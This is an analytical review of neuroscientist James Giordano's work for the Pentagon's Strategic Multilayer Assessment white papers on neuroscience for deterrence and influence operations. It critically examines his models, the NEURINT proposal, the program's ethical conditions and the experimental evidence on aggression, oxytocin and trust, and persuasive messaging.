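# James Giordano's work on neuroscience for the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment

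## The Strategic Multilayer Assessment and Giordano's part in its reports

James Giordano is an American neuroscientist who also studies the ethics of brain research. Starting in 2012, he wrote for a series of white papers on the military uses of brain science and helped edit several of them. The papers appeared under the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a US Joint Staff program that brings together government and outside experts to study problems for military commands and publishes some of the results. The contributors wanted to know whether brain science could help commanders understand why people turn to political violence, and deter or persuade those people.

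For most of this period Giordano was a professor of neurology at Georgetown University Medical Center and worked in its neuroethics program. In July 2012 he was still affiliated with the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank near Washington, and by 2021 he was also affiliated with the US Naval War College. He has served SMA as an advisory fellow and now works at the National Defense University, the Defense Department's university in Washington.

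### How SMA works

Sarah Canna, an analyst at the research contractor NSI, described the program in a chapter of *White Paper on Assessing and Anticipating Threats to US Security Interests*, by Votel, Canna and colleagues (2016). In her account, SMA is a think tank inside the Joint Staff that serves the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or in a field such as special operations. It takes on planning problems that require several agencies and disciplines and fall outside the core competence of any single service. It brings together participants from the government, universities, industry and think tanks through workshops, conferences and written collections, rather than keeping a large research staff of its own.

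J-39, the global operations office within the Joint Staff's operations directorate (J-3), accepted and coordinated the projects, while a technology office under the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering carried them out. *5th Annual SMA Conference* (Canna and Popp, 2011) describes much the same division of labor. Hriar Cabayan was the person most closely tied to the program in these years. *White Paper on Influence in an Age of Rising Connectedness* (Grynkewich, Astorino-Courtois and colleagues, 2017) lists him under "Joint Staff, J-39, Strategic Multilayer Assessment". He also sat on the editorial board of the July 2012 volume and helped edit those of 2013 and 2014. The program outlasted these papers; NSI's *Emerging Chem-Bio (and Neuro-cognitive) and Data/Computational Science Capabilities and Threats* (2024) credits research done for an SMA branch of J-3.

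A typical white paper is a collection of short chapters by people who do not necessarily agree. The March 2016 volume has 28 contributors, including university psychologists, a scientist from a defense contractor, five soldiers from Army Special Operations Command and a four-star general, who wrote the foreword. One executive editor oversaw the content, and two "integration editors" from contractors assembled it. When a paper was ready, SMA emailed it out and held a discussion. Wall (2015), in *ISIL White Paper rollout*, forwarded one such email, signed by the "SMA Management Team" at J-39. The paper was attached, and recipients were invited to join a 90-minute panel in a Pentagon room or by telephone.

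The title pages carry a standard disclaimer that the paper represents the views of its contributing authors, not official US government policy. It appears on the papers Giordano edited and on those to which he only contributed, including Tovo, Linera and colleagues (2016), *White Paper on Bio-Psycho-Social Applications to Cognitive Engagement*. In *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)*, by Giordano and DiEuliis (2021), the disclaimer also covers the authors' employers.

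The disclaimer limits what readers can infer from a chapter. An SMA white paper is advice, and no command had to adopt it. The phrase "approved for public release" means that the text may be distributed and implies no judgment on its science. The generals' forewords are slightly better evidence of official support, since they show that senior officers wanted this kind of work. General Joseph Votel, who then led US Special Operations Command, called the March 2016 collection an important step and looked forward to more research. His remarks show support for the line of inquiry, but not necessarily for any particular claim about the brain.

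### Why the program turned to brain science

SMA first took up neuroscience in its work on terrorism. According to Canna, the first SMA publication to draw on neuroscience was a January 2010 volume on threats to the American homeland, in which two chapters dealt with psychology and biology. In one of them, Thomas O'Connor of Austin Peay State University tied grievance, envy and a sense of injustice to biological causes and argued that sociology alone could not explain a person's readiness for violence.

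A workshop followed on December 1 and 2, 2010, in Bethesda, Maryland. Canna (2010) reported in *Neurobiology Insights on Political Violence* that the hosts were the National Institutes of Health, US Strategic Command (the command responsible for nuclear deterrence), the Joint Staff and the SMA office, and that nearly 80 people from government, universities and industry attended. According to NSI's account, the opening speakers prepared the audience to look critically at the limits of the research as well as its uses. Canna's later summary is franker about those limits. Most panelists stressed that it was too early to apply current findings to real security problems, yet all of them agreed that the tools of neuroscience would improve deterrence and messaging. Both views recur in the papers of the next decade, which usually give more prominence to the second.

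*Neuroscience Insights on Radicalization and Mobilization to Violence* (Canna, St. Clair and Desjardins, 2012), a review that three NSI analysts prepared for the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, gives the clearest reason for going on despite the doubts. The analysts wrote that social science had told planners who becomes radical, what radicals do and, more recently, how the change happens. They hoped neuroscience would explain why, and so take analysts beyond correlations. They also pointed to two National Research Council reports, from 2008 and 2009, that had named neurocognitive research as an opportunity for national defense. But they acknowledged that the field was young, that its experiments were narrow in scope and took place in controlled laboratories, and that few researchers had applied the results to security. They had condensed about 3,000 pages of SMA material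 to 60 and admitted that they had left out many of the limitations of the findings, which a planner who saw only the 60 pages would therefore miss.

The interest in brain science also had a strategic motive. At SMA's November 2011 conference, also held at the National Institutes of Health, Lieutenant General Michael Flynn argued that the government kept preparing for wars when it should study what comes before them. Flynn repeated the argument in the preface to *National Security Challenges*, by Adelman, Amir-ghessemi and colleagues (2012), and wrote that insurgents had won 22 of the 32 major insurgencies since 1960. If force worked that poorly, a method for preventing violence early was appealing, and brain science was one of several candidates. The same volume has chapters on social media monitoring, state fragility and the mathematics of complex systems.

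### Three terms

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by making an opponent expect to lose more than they gain by it. The classic case is nuclear retaliation, where an attacker gains nothing by striking first because a ruinous reply is certain. Writers in this literature often use the word more broadly. *Chem-Bio and Data and Cyberscientific and Technological (CB-DCST) Tools and Techniques*, for instance, treats deterrence as work aimed at influencing "the intent and activities of individual and collective others", which would include most persuasion. Here the word has the narrower sense unless a source clearly uses the wider one.

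*Influence operations* are planned efforts to change what a foreign audience believes, feels or does. The main military form is military information support operations (MISO), messaging that the armed forces formerly called psychological operations (PSYOP). Both overlap with deterrence, because a threat is also a message, but an influence operation may offer belonging or status, while a deterrent only threatens a penalty.

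*NeuroS/T* is Giordano's abbreviation for neuroscience and neurotechnology, the methods used to assess or affect the nervous system. His 2012 chapter lists several assessment methods: brain imaging, which locates activity well but times it poorly; electrical and magnetic recordings, which do the reverse; and genetic and protein tests. Affecting the nervous system sometimes involves drugs or implants, but in the papers on deterrence and terrorism it mostly means choosing words, stories and signals based on a theory of how a brain will respond. One example is "neurodeterrence", the label in Fay and Barraza (2014), *NeuroS&T Influence and Deterrence Effects*, for using knowledge about the evolution and biology of thought and social behavior in deterrence planning.

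### What Giordano wrote and what he edited

Giordano's most frequent collaborator was Diane DiEuliis, who worked at the Department of Health and Human Services when the series began and later moved to the National Defense University. The two wrote *A Primer on the Neurocognitive Science of Aggression, Decision Making, and Deterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2017) and edited the 2015 paper on the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL). The 2013 volume on aggression is *Neurobiology of Aggression* (DiEuliis and Cabayan, 2013). The credits below come from the title pages, except those for 2013 and 2014, which come from the publisher's listing, and those for 2015, which come from later citations.

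| Date | Subject and short name | Giordano's credit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Long-term security challenges: Adelman and colleagues | Contributing author, one chapter |
| February 2013 | Aggression and deterrence: DiEuliis and Cabayan | Contributing author, one chapter |
| May 2014 | Influence and deterrence: Fay and Barraza | Contributing author and one of five editors |
| May or June 2015 | ISIL behavior and messaging | Co-editor with DiEuliis; contributing author |
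| March 2016 | Violence and terrorism: Votel and colleagues | Executive editor; contributing author |
| October 2016 | Cognitive engagement: Tovo and colleagues | Contributing author |
| 2017 | Primer on aggression and deterrence: DiEuliis and Giordano | Second of two authors |
| August 2017 | Influence and connectedness: Grynkewich and colleagues | Contributing author |
| May 2021 | Biosecurity risks: Giordano and DiEuliis | First of two authors |

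Giordano's part in the 2012 output was small. He wrote six pages of the July volume, on assessing and affecting social behavior, and was not on its eight-member editorial board. He is not among the authors that the December 2012 review draws on. Two NSI analysts, Abigail Desjardins and Rick Orlina, wrote the paper on extremism and the internet that SMA issued in October 2012, and NSI does not list Giordano as a contributor to its companion on influence and extremism. SMA had been exploring the subject for two years before his first chapter appeared.

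The sources disagree about who edited the 2013 volume. The publisher credits DiEuliis and Cabayan as editors and lists Giordano as a contributor, with a chapter in the third part. *Development and Employment of Neurocognitive Science in Intelligence Operations* (2017), by Giordano, Casebeer and colleagues, cites the same volume with Giordano as sole editor. The publisher's version is more likely, partly because the 2017 reference list also seems to get another SMA credit wrong. It names Cabayan and others as editors of what appears to be the December 2012 review, whose title page names Canna, St. Clair and Desjardins. A library record also supports the publisher's version. Stanford's Europe Center lists Giordano's chapter, *Toward a Systems Continuum* (2013), under Giordano, Benedikter, DiEuliis and Cabayan, but Giordano's own 2016 citation gives only himself and Roland Benedikter. The two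 extra names would make sense if a cataloger had added the volume's editors to the chapter's author list.

The confusion over who edited the 2014 report comes from the publisher's own page. Its heading lists Brigadier General Tim Fay and Jorge Barraza under "Author | Editor", but they are just the first two names in the list of contributors, which puts the general first and everyone else in alphabetical order. A separate list at the foot of the page names Cabayan, William Casebeer, DiEuliis, Giordano and Nicholas Wright as editors. That list is specific and the heading looks like a by-product of cataloging, so Giordano was probably one of five editors.

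Nobody disputes that Giordano and DiEuliis edited the 2015 paper, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because they co-wrote both works that name them as editors. The month is also uncertain. In the March 2016 volume, Giordano, DiEuliis and Casebeer dated the paper to May, and Canna dated it to June. SMA sent its email on July 1.

Giordano's part is clearest in the March 2016 report, whose title page names him alone as executive editor. He also wrote the ten-page executive summary and co-wrote two of the 19 chapters. One, with Celeste Chen, covers the "bio-psychosocial approach", which explains behavior through interacting biological, psychological and social causes. The other, with DiEuliis and Casebeer, is about emotion. Other people wrote the remaining 17 chapters, which include much of the concrete advice. Victoria Romero wrote about how ISIL recruiters appeal to adolescents, Nicholas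 Wright about surprise and fear, and Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko about anger after terrorist attacks.

Giordano's executive summary attributes each of these arguments to its author. His three-page chapter in the October 2016 volume repeats, in nearly the same words, Romero's four rules for counter-messages, Wright's three points about terrorism's impact, and McCauley and Moskalenko's four points about anger, but he doesn't name any of them in those passages. Someone who read only the October paper could easily take all of these points for Giordano's own findings. Canna's chapter is a better guide to his own work. She indexed the causes of aggression discussed across the SMA papers and noted who had written about each. Under "neuro-ecology", the study of how nervous systems interact with the groups, places and cultures around them, she cited five chapters, four written or co-written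 by Giordano and one by DiEuliis.

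## What Giordano argued about deterrence, influence and political violence

### From neuroecology to neurodeterrence

Giordano's argument starts from neuroecology, the view that brains and their surroundings shape each other, which he put forward in his 2013 chapter, *Toward a Systems Continuum*. He and Celeste Chen gave the example of London taxi drivers in the March 2016 volume by Votel and colleagues. The drivers' hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, grows in proportion to their time on the job, so finding their way around the city changes their brains.

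According to SMA's summary of the 2013 volume by DiEuliis and Cabayan, Giordano argued for using neuroscience and technology (neuroS/T) in security work because understanding the neural processes involved might show researchers what inclines people toward cooperation or violence. But he warned that people could misread neuroscience and build fallacious arguments on it, questioned whether existing law and ethics were mature enough to govern its use, and wanted stringent technical and legal guidelines in place first. Four years later, in a paper proposing a new use for the science, he and five co-authors still wrote that the existing guidelines might be inadequate.

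Neurodeterrence, as defined in the 2014 volume by Fay and Barraza, adds a claim about evolution that came largely from other contributors. In the 2013 volume, Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi argued that deterrence was part of human psychology long before nuclear weapons, because groups had threatened one another for millennia and an attack was likely to bring revenge. DiEuliis and Giordano later included a version of this claim as an assumption in their own definition. Neurodeterrence was meant to help planners interpret behavior that doesn't seem to follow rational or mathematical models. The 2014 contributors warned that neuroscience has technical limits and should not serve as a "stand-alone or absolute toolkit" for understanding violence.

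Even if the evolutionary story is right, planners may not gain much from it. Governments made effective threats for centuries without knowing anything about the brain. Neurodeterrence is useful only if it changes some decision about what to threaten or when, and defining the term doesn't establish that it does. The 2014 volume contains one fairly concrete idea that could change such decisions, "prediction error", which is the gap between what people expect and what happens. A surprising move has more impact than an expected one, so a government could deliberately make its moves more or less surprising. That proposal owes more to Nicholas Wright than to Giordano.

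### The 2017 model

The 2017 primer by DiEuliis and Giordano gives the fullest version of the theory. In their model, aggression and decision-making affect each other, and deterrence affects both. A threat changes what an opponent feels and decides, and the opponent's response then changes which threats make sense.

Their account of aggression centers on three brain regions. The amygdala adds emotion to what a person perceives and can set off the fight-or-flight response. The hippocampus helps relate the present to past experience, and the frontal cortex helps determine whether a person acts on an impulse. Because the amygdala's networks serve both fear and aggression, a threat meant to deter someone could provoke an attack instead.

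This account fits impulsive violence better than planned violence. DiEuliis and Giordano distinguished impulsive aggression, usually a reaction to something in the surroundings, from premeditated aggression, and acknowledged that researchers know less about the brain pathways behind premeditation. They added that many of the same regions appear to take part in both. Invasions and most terrorist attacks take planning, so the theory's main applications depend on that apparent overlap.

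To describe how people make decisions, DiEuliis and Giordano adapted the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force strategist, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. They added disposition at the start and consequences at the end, and called the result the D-OODA-C ("doo-dak") loop. Disposition is what past experience, and the emotion attached to it, has inclined a person to notice and believe. Consequences are both the results a person predicts before acting and the actual results, which become memories and adjust the disposition for next time.

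Suppose a militia commander lost fighters to an attack during a ceasefire. When government trucks move during the next ceasefire, the commander notices them sooner, assumes another attack is starting and opens fire. If the government shoots back, the commander takes that as confirmation, even if the trucks were carrying food. The loop is a useful reminder that two commanders can interpret the same signal differently. But DiEuliis and Giordano didn't specify how heavily past experience weighs against present evidence, so a planner can't use the loop to predict which commander will fire.

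According to the primer, a "valuation network" in the brain weighs up possible actions, and a "cognitive control network" then holds an action back or lets it go ahead. DiEuliis and Giordano approximated the valuation with a formula:

V = EG − EL

V is the value of an action, EG the expected gain and EL the expected loss. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Situation | Value of attacking | Value of doing nothing | Better choice |
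|---|---|---|---|
| Attack brings a gain of 6 and a loss of 4 | +2 | 0 | Attack |
| A threat raises the loss to 9 | −3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| The loss is 9, and doing nothing costs 5 | −3 | −5 | Attack |
| As above, but losses count double | −12 | −10 | Do nothing |

In the first two rows the formula gives the result a planner would want. But doing nothing can also lead to losses, for instance for a government that expects its rival to strike anyway, and the formula has no term for them. A planner who looked only at the −3 would conclude that the threat was already large enough. Working out V for each option and comparing the results would fix this. The primer mentions that the valuation network compares actions, but the formula covers one action at a time. The comparison also shows that, besides raising the expected loss from acting above 11, the deterring side can bring the loss from doing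 nothing below 3, perhaps with a believable promise not to attack.

The last row reflects loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. DiEuliis and Giordano listed it among the findings on human choice but left it out of the formula. Including it reverses the answer for the figures above.

Deterrence also depends on whether the attacker believes punishment will follow. If an attack would gain 6 and the attacker sees only a one-in-three chance of a punishment of 9, the expected loss is 3 and attacking is still worth 3. Giordano and Chen made a related point in 2016, quoting the strategist Thomas Schelling: "The hardest part is communicating our own intentions." They concluded that successful deterrence depends on a narrative of threat that produces the right response in the brains of its audience, given that audience's culture.

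DiEuliis and Giordano wrote that people process "sacred values", ideals they treat as beyond bargaining, in different brain networks from ordinary costs and benefits, and that a threat to those values can provoke outrage and aggression. A larger threat of this kind might therefore make an attack more likely, contrary to the formula, in which a larger expected loss always makes attacking less attractive.

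The primer is also inconsistent about whether to leave an opponent a way out. DiEuliis and Giordano wrote that a close and likely threat is more apt to provoke aggression when there are fewer ways to escape it, having compared such cases to a cornered animal. But two sentences later, they wrote that aggression becomes more likely "as options to reduce or avoid threats increase". They then wrote that removing every escape tends to suppress many kinds of behavior, an effect they had linked to "learned helplessness".

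"Increase" may be a slip for "decrease". Aggression would then rise as the exits close and collapse once none remains, which is coherent but doesn't explain why a cornered animal fights when it has no exit. The passage cites no experiment that could settle the matter, and a planner could use it to justify either blocking every exit or leaving one open.

### Terrorism and the bio-psychosocial approach

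Giordano had applied these ideas to terrorism before the primer appeared. His chapter in the 2015 paper on ISIL dealt with the neurocognitive basis of aggression and whether brain science could help assess and change the group's narratives. In March 2016, he and Chen drew on the chapter for their account of conflict.

Giordano and Chen took their framework from the physician George Engel, who argued in 1977 that medicine should treat patients as biological organisms living psychological and social lives. They denied reducing behavior to brain activity. In their view, neurobiology explains part of a person's psychology, which makes sense only in its social setting. A change at any of these levels can affect the others, so a planner who wants to alter group behavior could start with biology, beliefs or living conditions.

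In their account, conflict begins when people notice that their needs or values are incompatible, or that they want the same scarce resource. Members of each group favor their own side and come to see the other as less than human. Positions then "freeze," meaning that the dispute becomes part of how each side understands the world, and an offer to negotiate can feel like an attack on the group's identity. This would help explain why a settlement that looks reasonable to outsiders can fail.

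Giordano and Chen relied on Charlie Winter's study of ISIL propaganda, which found that the group's official outlets issued more than 1,000 items in one month, over half of them showing civilian life in an orderly, prosperous utopia. They suggested discrediting the offer of membership in this utopia and giving potential recruits other groups to belong to. They also wanted to undercut the story of Sunni victimhood that ISIL used to justify its violence, and to portray the group's enemies as human beings.

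The chapter gives a neural reason for humanizing the enemy: people are biologically primed to recognize others as social agents, and ISIL's dehumanizing videos "could very well" weaken that response in its followers. It cites no study that tested this in ISIL members. Most of the chapter's advice is based on Winter's analysis and the work of terrorism researchers such as Jessica Stern, and does not depend on the neuroscience.

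Giordano's chapter in the October 2016 volume by Tovo and colleagues dealt more directly with operations. He applied the approach to terrorist recruitment and MISO messages, and suggested that special operations forces could adopt the equipment and techniques of "media neuroscience", the study of how the brain responds to media. But he wrote that how to use such tools in practice "remains a work-in-progress".

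### NEURINT

NEURINT, or "neurocognitive intelligence", was the most specific use Giordano proposed. He had developed the idea with the neuroscientist Rachel Wurzman, and they and other colleagues set it out for intelligence agencies in 2017.

Analysts would collect biometric observations of people during conversation or surveillance, along with narratives from social media and other electronic sources. They would use both to suggest which brain systems were active when a person spoke or acted. That would add context to human intelligence (from people) and signals intelligence (from intercepted communications). It could also help analysts decide what to filter out and how to interpret the rest.

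Giordano and colleagues then proposed using the same information to shape messages, by matching communication to an audience's "cognitive styles" and perceptual sensitivities and writing narratives for maximum effect on its thinking. They also proposed influencing the content of target groups' own messages. They saw this as a "force multiplier" for existing methods, not a replacement.

Under the NEURINT proposal, an analyst would read a text or watch a face, infer the person's brain state without having to measure it, and use that to predict what the person will do. Unless independent evidence links the words to the brain state and the brain state to the action, inferring the brain state adds nothing to an ordinary reading of the text. Giordano and colleagues supplied no comparison between analysts who used NEURINT and those who didn't.

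They acknowledged that its methods were "yet to be fully developed" and pointed to two government research programs as early steps. The intelligence community's TRUST program tried to use people's own responses to one another to judge trustworthiness. Narrative Networks, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), aimed to find better ways to interpret and influence extremist groups.

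NEURINT also fits poorly with the rest of the theory. Giordano and colleagues hoped to define neural and cognitive patterns "representative – if not predictive – of aggression and violence". But DiEuliis and Giordano's primer repeated a lesson from the 2013 volume, that it is easier to change the situations in which violence occurs than to identify the people who will commit it. That lesson supports the advice about alternative groups for recruits far better than reading individual minds from a distance.

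### From "assessed" to "affected"

Both the primer and NEURINT depend on the idea, as DiEuliis and Giordano put it, that "what can be assessed may be affected." Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because "may" means only that an effect is possible. Their conclusion that neuroS/T could be a viable toolkit for influence and deterrence requires much more than that possibility.

Measuring brain activity doesn't give anyone control over it, and Giordano himself put assessment tools in a separate category in *Neurotechnological Progress*. For an influence operation to work as the primer suggests, the measured brain activity would have to help cause the behavior, not just accompany it. The operators would also need a message that changes that activity in a foreign audience they can't bring into a laboratory, and the change would have to push behavior in the intended direction. An experiment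 might establish one of these links without establishing the others.

Lie detection shows that even assessment can fail. In *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (2012), the bioethicists Tennison and Moreno explained that a polygraph measures stress, which is only a stand-in for deception. Brain scans have a similar limitation. A 2008 National Research Council report, to which Moreno had contributed, cautioned that neurological measurements do not directly reveal psychological states. An analyst inferring brain states from social media posts would be relying on even more indirect evidence of what the person intends.

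### Ethical conditions and objections

Giordano and colleagues proposed three conditions for using neuroS/T in security work:

- The emphasis should be on preventing war.
- Operators should use only the least harmful methods, and only against realistically identified threats.
- Any use must be admissible under the most stringent current international law.

The conditions would rule out some uses of drugs and weapons but would do little to restrict persuasion. An "emphasis" on preventing war leaves room for other aims, and the same paper proposes manipulating people's psychological states to gain an advantage in "kinetic" deployments, meaning those that use force. The 2014 volume, which Giordano helped edit, includes in its list of possible applications using chat rooms as echo chambers "to effect greater social polarization". Deliberately dividing a society seems unlikely to meet the first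 condition unless the planners were confident it would prevent something worse.

The legal condition has a gap. Tennison, Moreno and Giordano wrote in *Security threats versus aggregated truths* that the treaties on biological and chemical weapons and the rules on dual-use research cover some brain science but not neurotechnologies. Where no law applies, even the most stringent legal standard offers little guidance. None of the three conditions mentions consent, which the foreign audience of a covert message cannot give.

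The ethicists Tennison and Moreno had raised broader objections. They argued that security agencies want promising tools quickly while scientists validate them slowly, so the military could deploy methods before anyone had shown that they work. They also worried that soldiers might have little freedom to refuse a brain enhancement, because military law requires them to accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty. They warned that interrogators might break the Chemical Weapons Convention by using the hormone oxytocin to lower a suspect's defenses. They quoted the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who thought that most people would prefer a world without military neuroscience but that some in the Pentagon found the field "too delicious to ignore".

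Giordano shared the worry about premature use, which bears most directly on his deterrence papers. In a paper with Tennison and Moreno, he warned that the conflict between science and security has led to unethical experiments on people and to the use of untested technology. They also wrote that regulation is hard because an invention's effects may be unpredictable until people use it widely, and by then it may be too late to withdraw it.

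Giordano responded to calls to abstain from the research by arguing that other countries were pursuing it anyway. In 2017, he and colleagues wrote that nations that might not share American aims or rules were already using brain science in military and intelligence work. In the joint paper, Tennison and colleagues added that rivals could exploit the limits Western governments place on their own scientists. By 2021, Giordano and DiEuliis were describing rival powers and non-state groups as "already invested" in methods of influencing thought and behavior.

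The 2017 papers provide weak support for this. For its statement about other nations, the primer cites the website of the Human Brain Project, a civilian European research program whose neuroethics group included Giordano. The NEURINT paper cites four works on the point, and Giordano wrote or co-wrote all four.

Still, the reply has some force against the idea that American scientists should refuse. Tennison and Moreno reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. They thought cutting ties between science and defense would be impractical, since much neuroscience has both civilian and military uses, and might drive the work into secrecy. They preferred that scientists help write the rules, as nuclear scientists had contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s.

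Foreign interest in a method doesn't show that the method works. It is a good reason to study what rivals are doing and prepare defenses, but a much weaker reason to adopt the same techniques. It also doesn't settle who should supervise their use. Tennison and colleagues pointed to a review process that a National Research Council committee recommended in 2014, which runs from initial screening through monitoring and public engagement to periodic review, but they left open which agency should carry it out.

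## The experimental evidence behind the claims

Whether brain science can help with deterrence or persuasion depends on experiments, most of which researchers other than Giordano ran. DiEuliis and Giordano's primer relies on findings about aggression and sacred values. Paul Zak supplied the SMA papers' main claim about trust, and the claim about persuasive messages reflects Emily Falk's work. The 2014 volume, which Giordano helped edit, repeated both claims.

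### Impulsive and planned aggression

The 2013 volume by DiEuliis and Cabayan emphasized the amygdala and the frontal cortex before the primer did. Robert Sapolsky of Stanford, who wrote the volume's introduction, warned that it was "thoroughly simplistic" to treat the contrast between the two regions as emotion against thought. Allan Siegel of New Jersey Medical School added that planned aggression is hard to anticipate because the attacker perceives no threat and seems to feel little emotion.

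The model is older than the SMA papers. In *Neurobiology of Aggression and Violence*, Siever (2008) compared parts of the frontal cortex to brakes, which hold back drives from the amygdala and nearby regions. On this view, impulsive aggression happens when the drives are too strong for the brakes. People with frontal lobe injuries, for example, are more likely to use threats and physical intimidation in a conflict. But most of the studies Siever reviewed were of criminal offenders or psychiatric patients prone to impulsive aggression. In psychopathy, which involves more calculated aggression, the amygdala responds less than usual.

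Dugré, Hopfer and Winters (2025), in *The dark sides of the brain*, pooled 67 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. The studies compared 1,767 people, many with disorders linked to aggression, with 1,621 controls. They also tested whether brain activity in 825 others varied with their aggression scores. Dugré and colleagues ran two kinds of statistical analysis and concentrated on the regions that both identified.

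The left amygdala was linked to both impulsive and planned aggression, which supports the primer's statement that the two share some circuitry. But impulsive aggression also involved a midbrain area that handles defensive reactions in animals, whereas planned aggression involved an area associated with learning from rewards.

The evidence for the frontal "brakes" was weaker, because the lateral prefrontal cortex appeared in only one of the two analyses. Dugré and colleagues combined increases and decreases in activity, since the direction depends on the task a person does in the scanner. Their results therefore can't show whether aggressive people have an overactive amygdala or an underactive frontal cortex, which is what the model is about.

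Planned aggression is still studied less than impulsive aggression. Dugré and colleagues found 50 experiments on planned aggression and 107 on impulsive aggression, and only three tested whether brain activity tracked the severity of planned aggression. They pointed out that people sometimes retaliate days or weeks after a provocation, when the anger has passed, and that this may have more in common with predatory violence than with an outburst. Much political violence fits that description. In *A cognitive neuroscience approach to understanding aggression and its treatment*, Blair, Habel and colleagues (2025) treat choosing when to attack as a separate process from reacting to a threat or controlling an emotion.

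### Oxytocin and trust

Zak of Claremont Graduate University, who wrote the 2013 chapter on hormones, described oxytocin as a signal that another person, even a stranger, is safe. Zak reported that about 95% of people tested in laboratory trust games reciprocated the trust others showed them, and attributed this largely to oxytocin. Fay and Barraza were a little more careful in their 2014 volume, writing that oxytocin "appears to" draw attention to social cues and reduce the sense of threat.

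*Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, by Kosfeld, Heinrichs, Zak and colleagues (2005), reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Male students in Zurich inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo and played a game in pairs 50 minutes later. Both players started with 12 units of money. The "investor" could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units to an anonymous "trustee", and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. The trustee then decided how much to give back, if anything. An investor who sent all 12 units left the trustee with 48 and might get nothing back.

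Investors on oxytocin sent 17% more on average than those on placebo. Thirteen of the 29 on oxytocin sent the maximum every time, compared with six of the 29 on placebo. In a second experiment, a random mechanism replaced the trustee, and both groups sent the same amount on average. This control suggests that the hormone affected how investors dealt with people, not their willingness to take risks in general.

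The result was statistically fragile, however. Kosfeld and colleagues reported a probability of 0.029 that chance alone would produce such a difference, but they counted only differences in the direction they had predicted. Counting both directions raises the probability to about 0.058, just over the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

The experiment also does not support Zak's claim about repaying trust, because trustees on oxytocin returned no more money than trustees on placebo. Other researchers had looked for a link between trust and natural oxytocin levels in blood, but that evidence also has problems. In *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust*, Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues (2014) took 12 blood samples from each of 82 people over about six hours while they played a game that put trust under strain. The team, from the Air Force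 Research Laboratory and a military medical foundation, found no significant relationship. Their paper came out seven months after the 2014 SMA volume.

By 2015, six studies had failed to reproduce the 2005 result, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022). One possible explanation was that the later experimenters had kept the players apart, whereas the students in Zurich had sat together and been free to chat before the game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr, senior author on the 2005 paper, tested this explanation in 2020 with 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. According to the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?*, some of the men met in groups of eight beforehand and others stayed in private cubicles throughout. The researchers had registered their main hypothesis in advance, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the data. Oxytocin made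 no difference to the men who had met, and Declerck and colleagues concluded that the general claim that it increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

Charlotte Kroll and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 211 people and pooled their data with part of Declerck's. They reported that there was no meaningful effect. Romain Espinosa recommended their paper for Peer Community In Registered Reports, where reviewers assess a study's plan before its results.

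There is now better evidence for a narrower claim, that oxytocin makes distrustful men more trusting. In 2020, Declerck and colleagues noticed a possible effect among men in the cubicles who were distrustful to begin with, and several of the same researchers later tested it. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports their results, published in August 2026. Among 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire, those given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger. Adding comparable men from an earlier study brought the total to 578 and the difference to almost 17%. The researchers still found no reason to think that oxytocin makes people in general more trusting, and they didn't test women.

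So Zak's broad claim has failed, leaving a modest effect in one group of men who inhaled a dose of the hormone. A radio broadcast or a leaflet can't deliver that dose. The game is also a poor model of a confrontation between states. In the 2005 experiment, an investor could lose at most 4.80 Swiss francs on a single decision and never played the same trustee twice. A government deciding whether to believe a rival's promise has a history with that rival, takes advice from many people and could lose a war.

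### Brain responses to persuasive messages

Falk, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, contributed to the 2014 volume. According to the volume's summary, people's brain responses to a persuasive message can predict changes in their behavior more accurately than their attitudes and intentions can. If so, planners could test messages on a few volunteers in a brain scanner and might learn more than they would from a focus group.

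In a typical experiment, researchers scan people's brains while they watch or read messages, often about health, and later check whether their behavior has changed. *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease* cites several of Falk's early studies as evidence that brain activity can predict changes in behavior that people's own reports do not. *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* (2017) links later behavior to the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which help the brain judge what something is worth.

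The main test since then is *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025), in which Christin Scholz, Hang-Yee Chan and colleagues, including Falk, reanalyzed raw data from 16 fMRI datasets covering 572 people and 739 messages. Messages tended to be more effective when they produced more brain activity associated with reward and with thinking about other people. This held for the people scanned and for large audiences who were not scanned, which is the case that matters to a military planner. But the strength of the results varied with the context, as the Annenberg School for Communication acknowledges in *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*.

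This evidence is stronger than the support for the oxytocin claim, but it doesn't settle whether brain data predict behavior better than stated intentions do. Settling that requires comparing the two directly in the same people. *Individual Differences in Brain Responses* describes substantially better predictions when researchers add brain activity to questionnaires, which supports using both rather than dropping the questionnaire. The measure of behavior also matters, because people may misremember or exaggerate what they did. Ahn, Falk and colleagues avoided this problem in a pooled analysis of four studies by using pedometers and accelerometers to record the physical activity of 240 people.

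The audiences in this research differ greatly from those in the SMA papers. Scholz and colleagues pooled messages from areas such as marketing and health campaigns. Someone who watches an advertisement about exercise usually has nothing against the sender and may already want to exercise more. A potential ISIL recruit may regard the US government as an enemy, and volunteers in Philadelphia might react quite differently to the same video. A scan can also only help choose among messages already written.

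### Sacred values in the scanner

In their primer, DiEuliis and Giordano wrote that thinking about ordinary values tends to activate brain networks for reward and cost-benefit analysis, while thinking about sacred values engages areas more involved in emotion and a person's sense of self.

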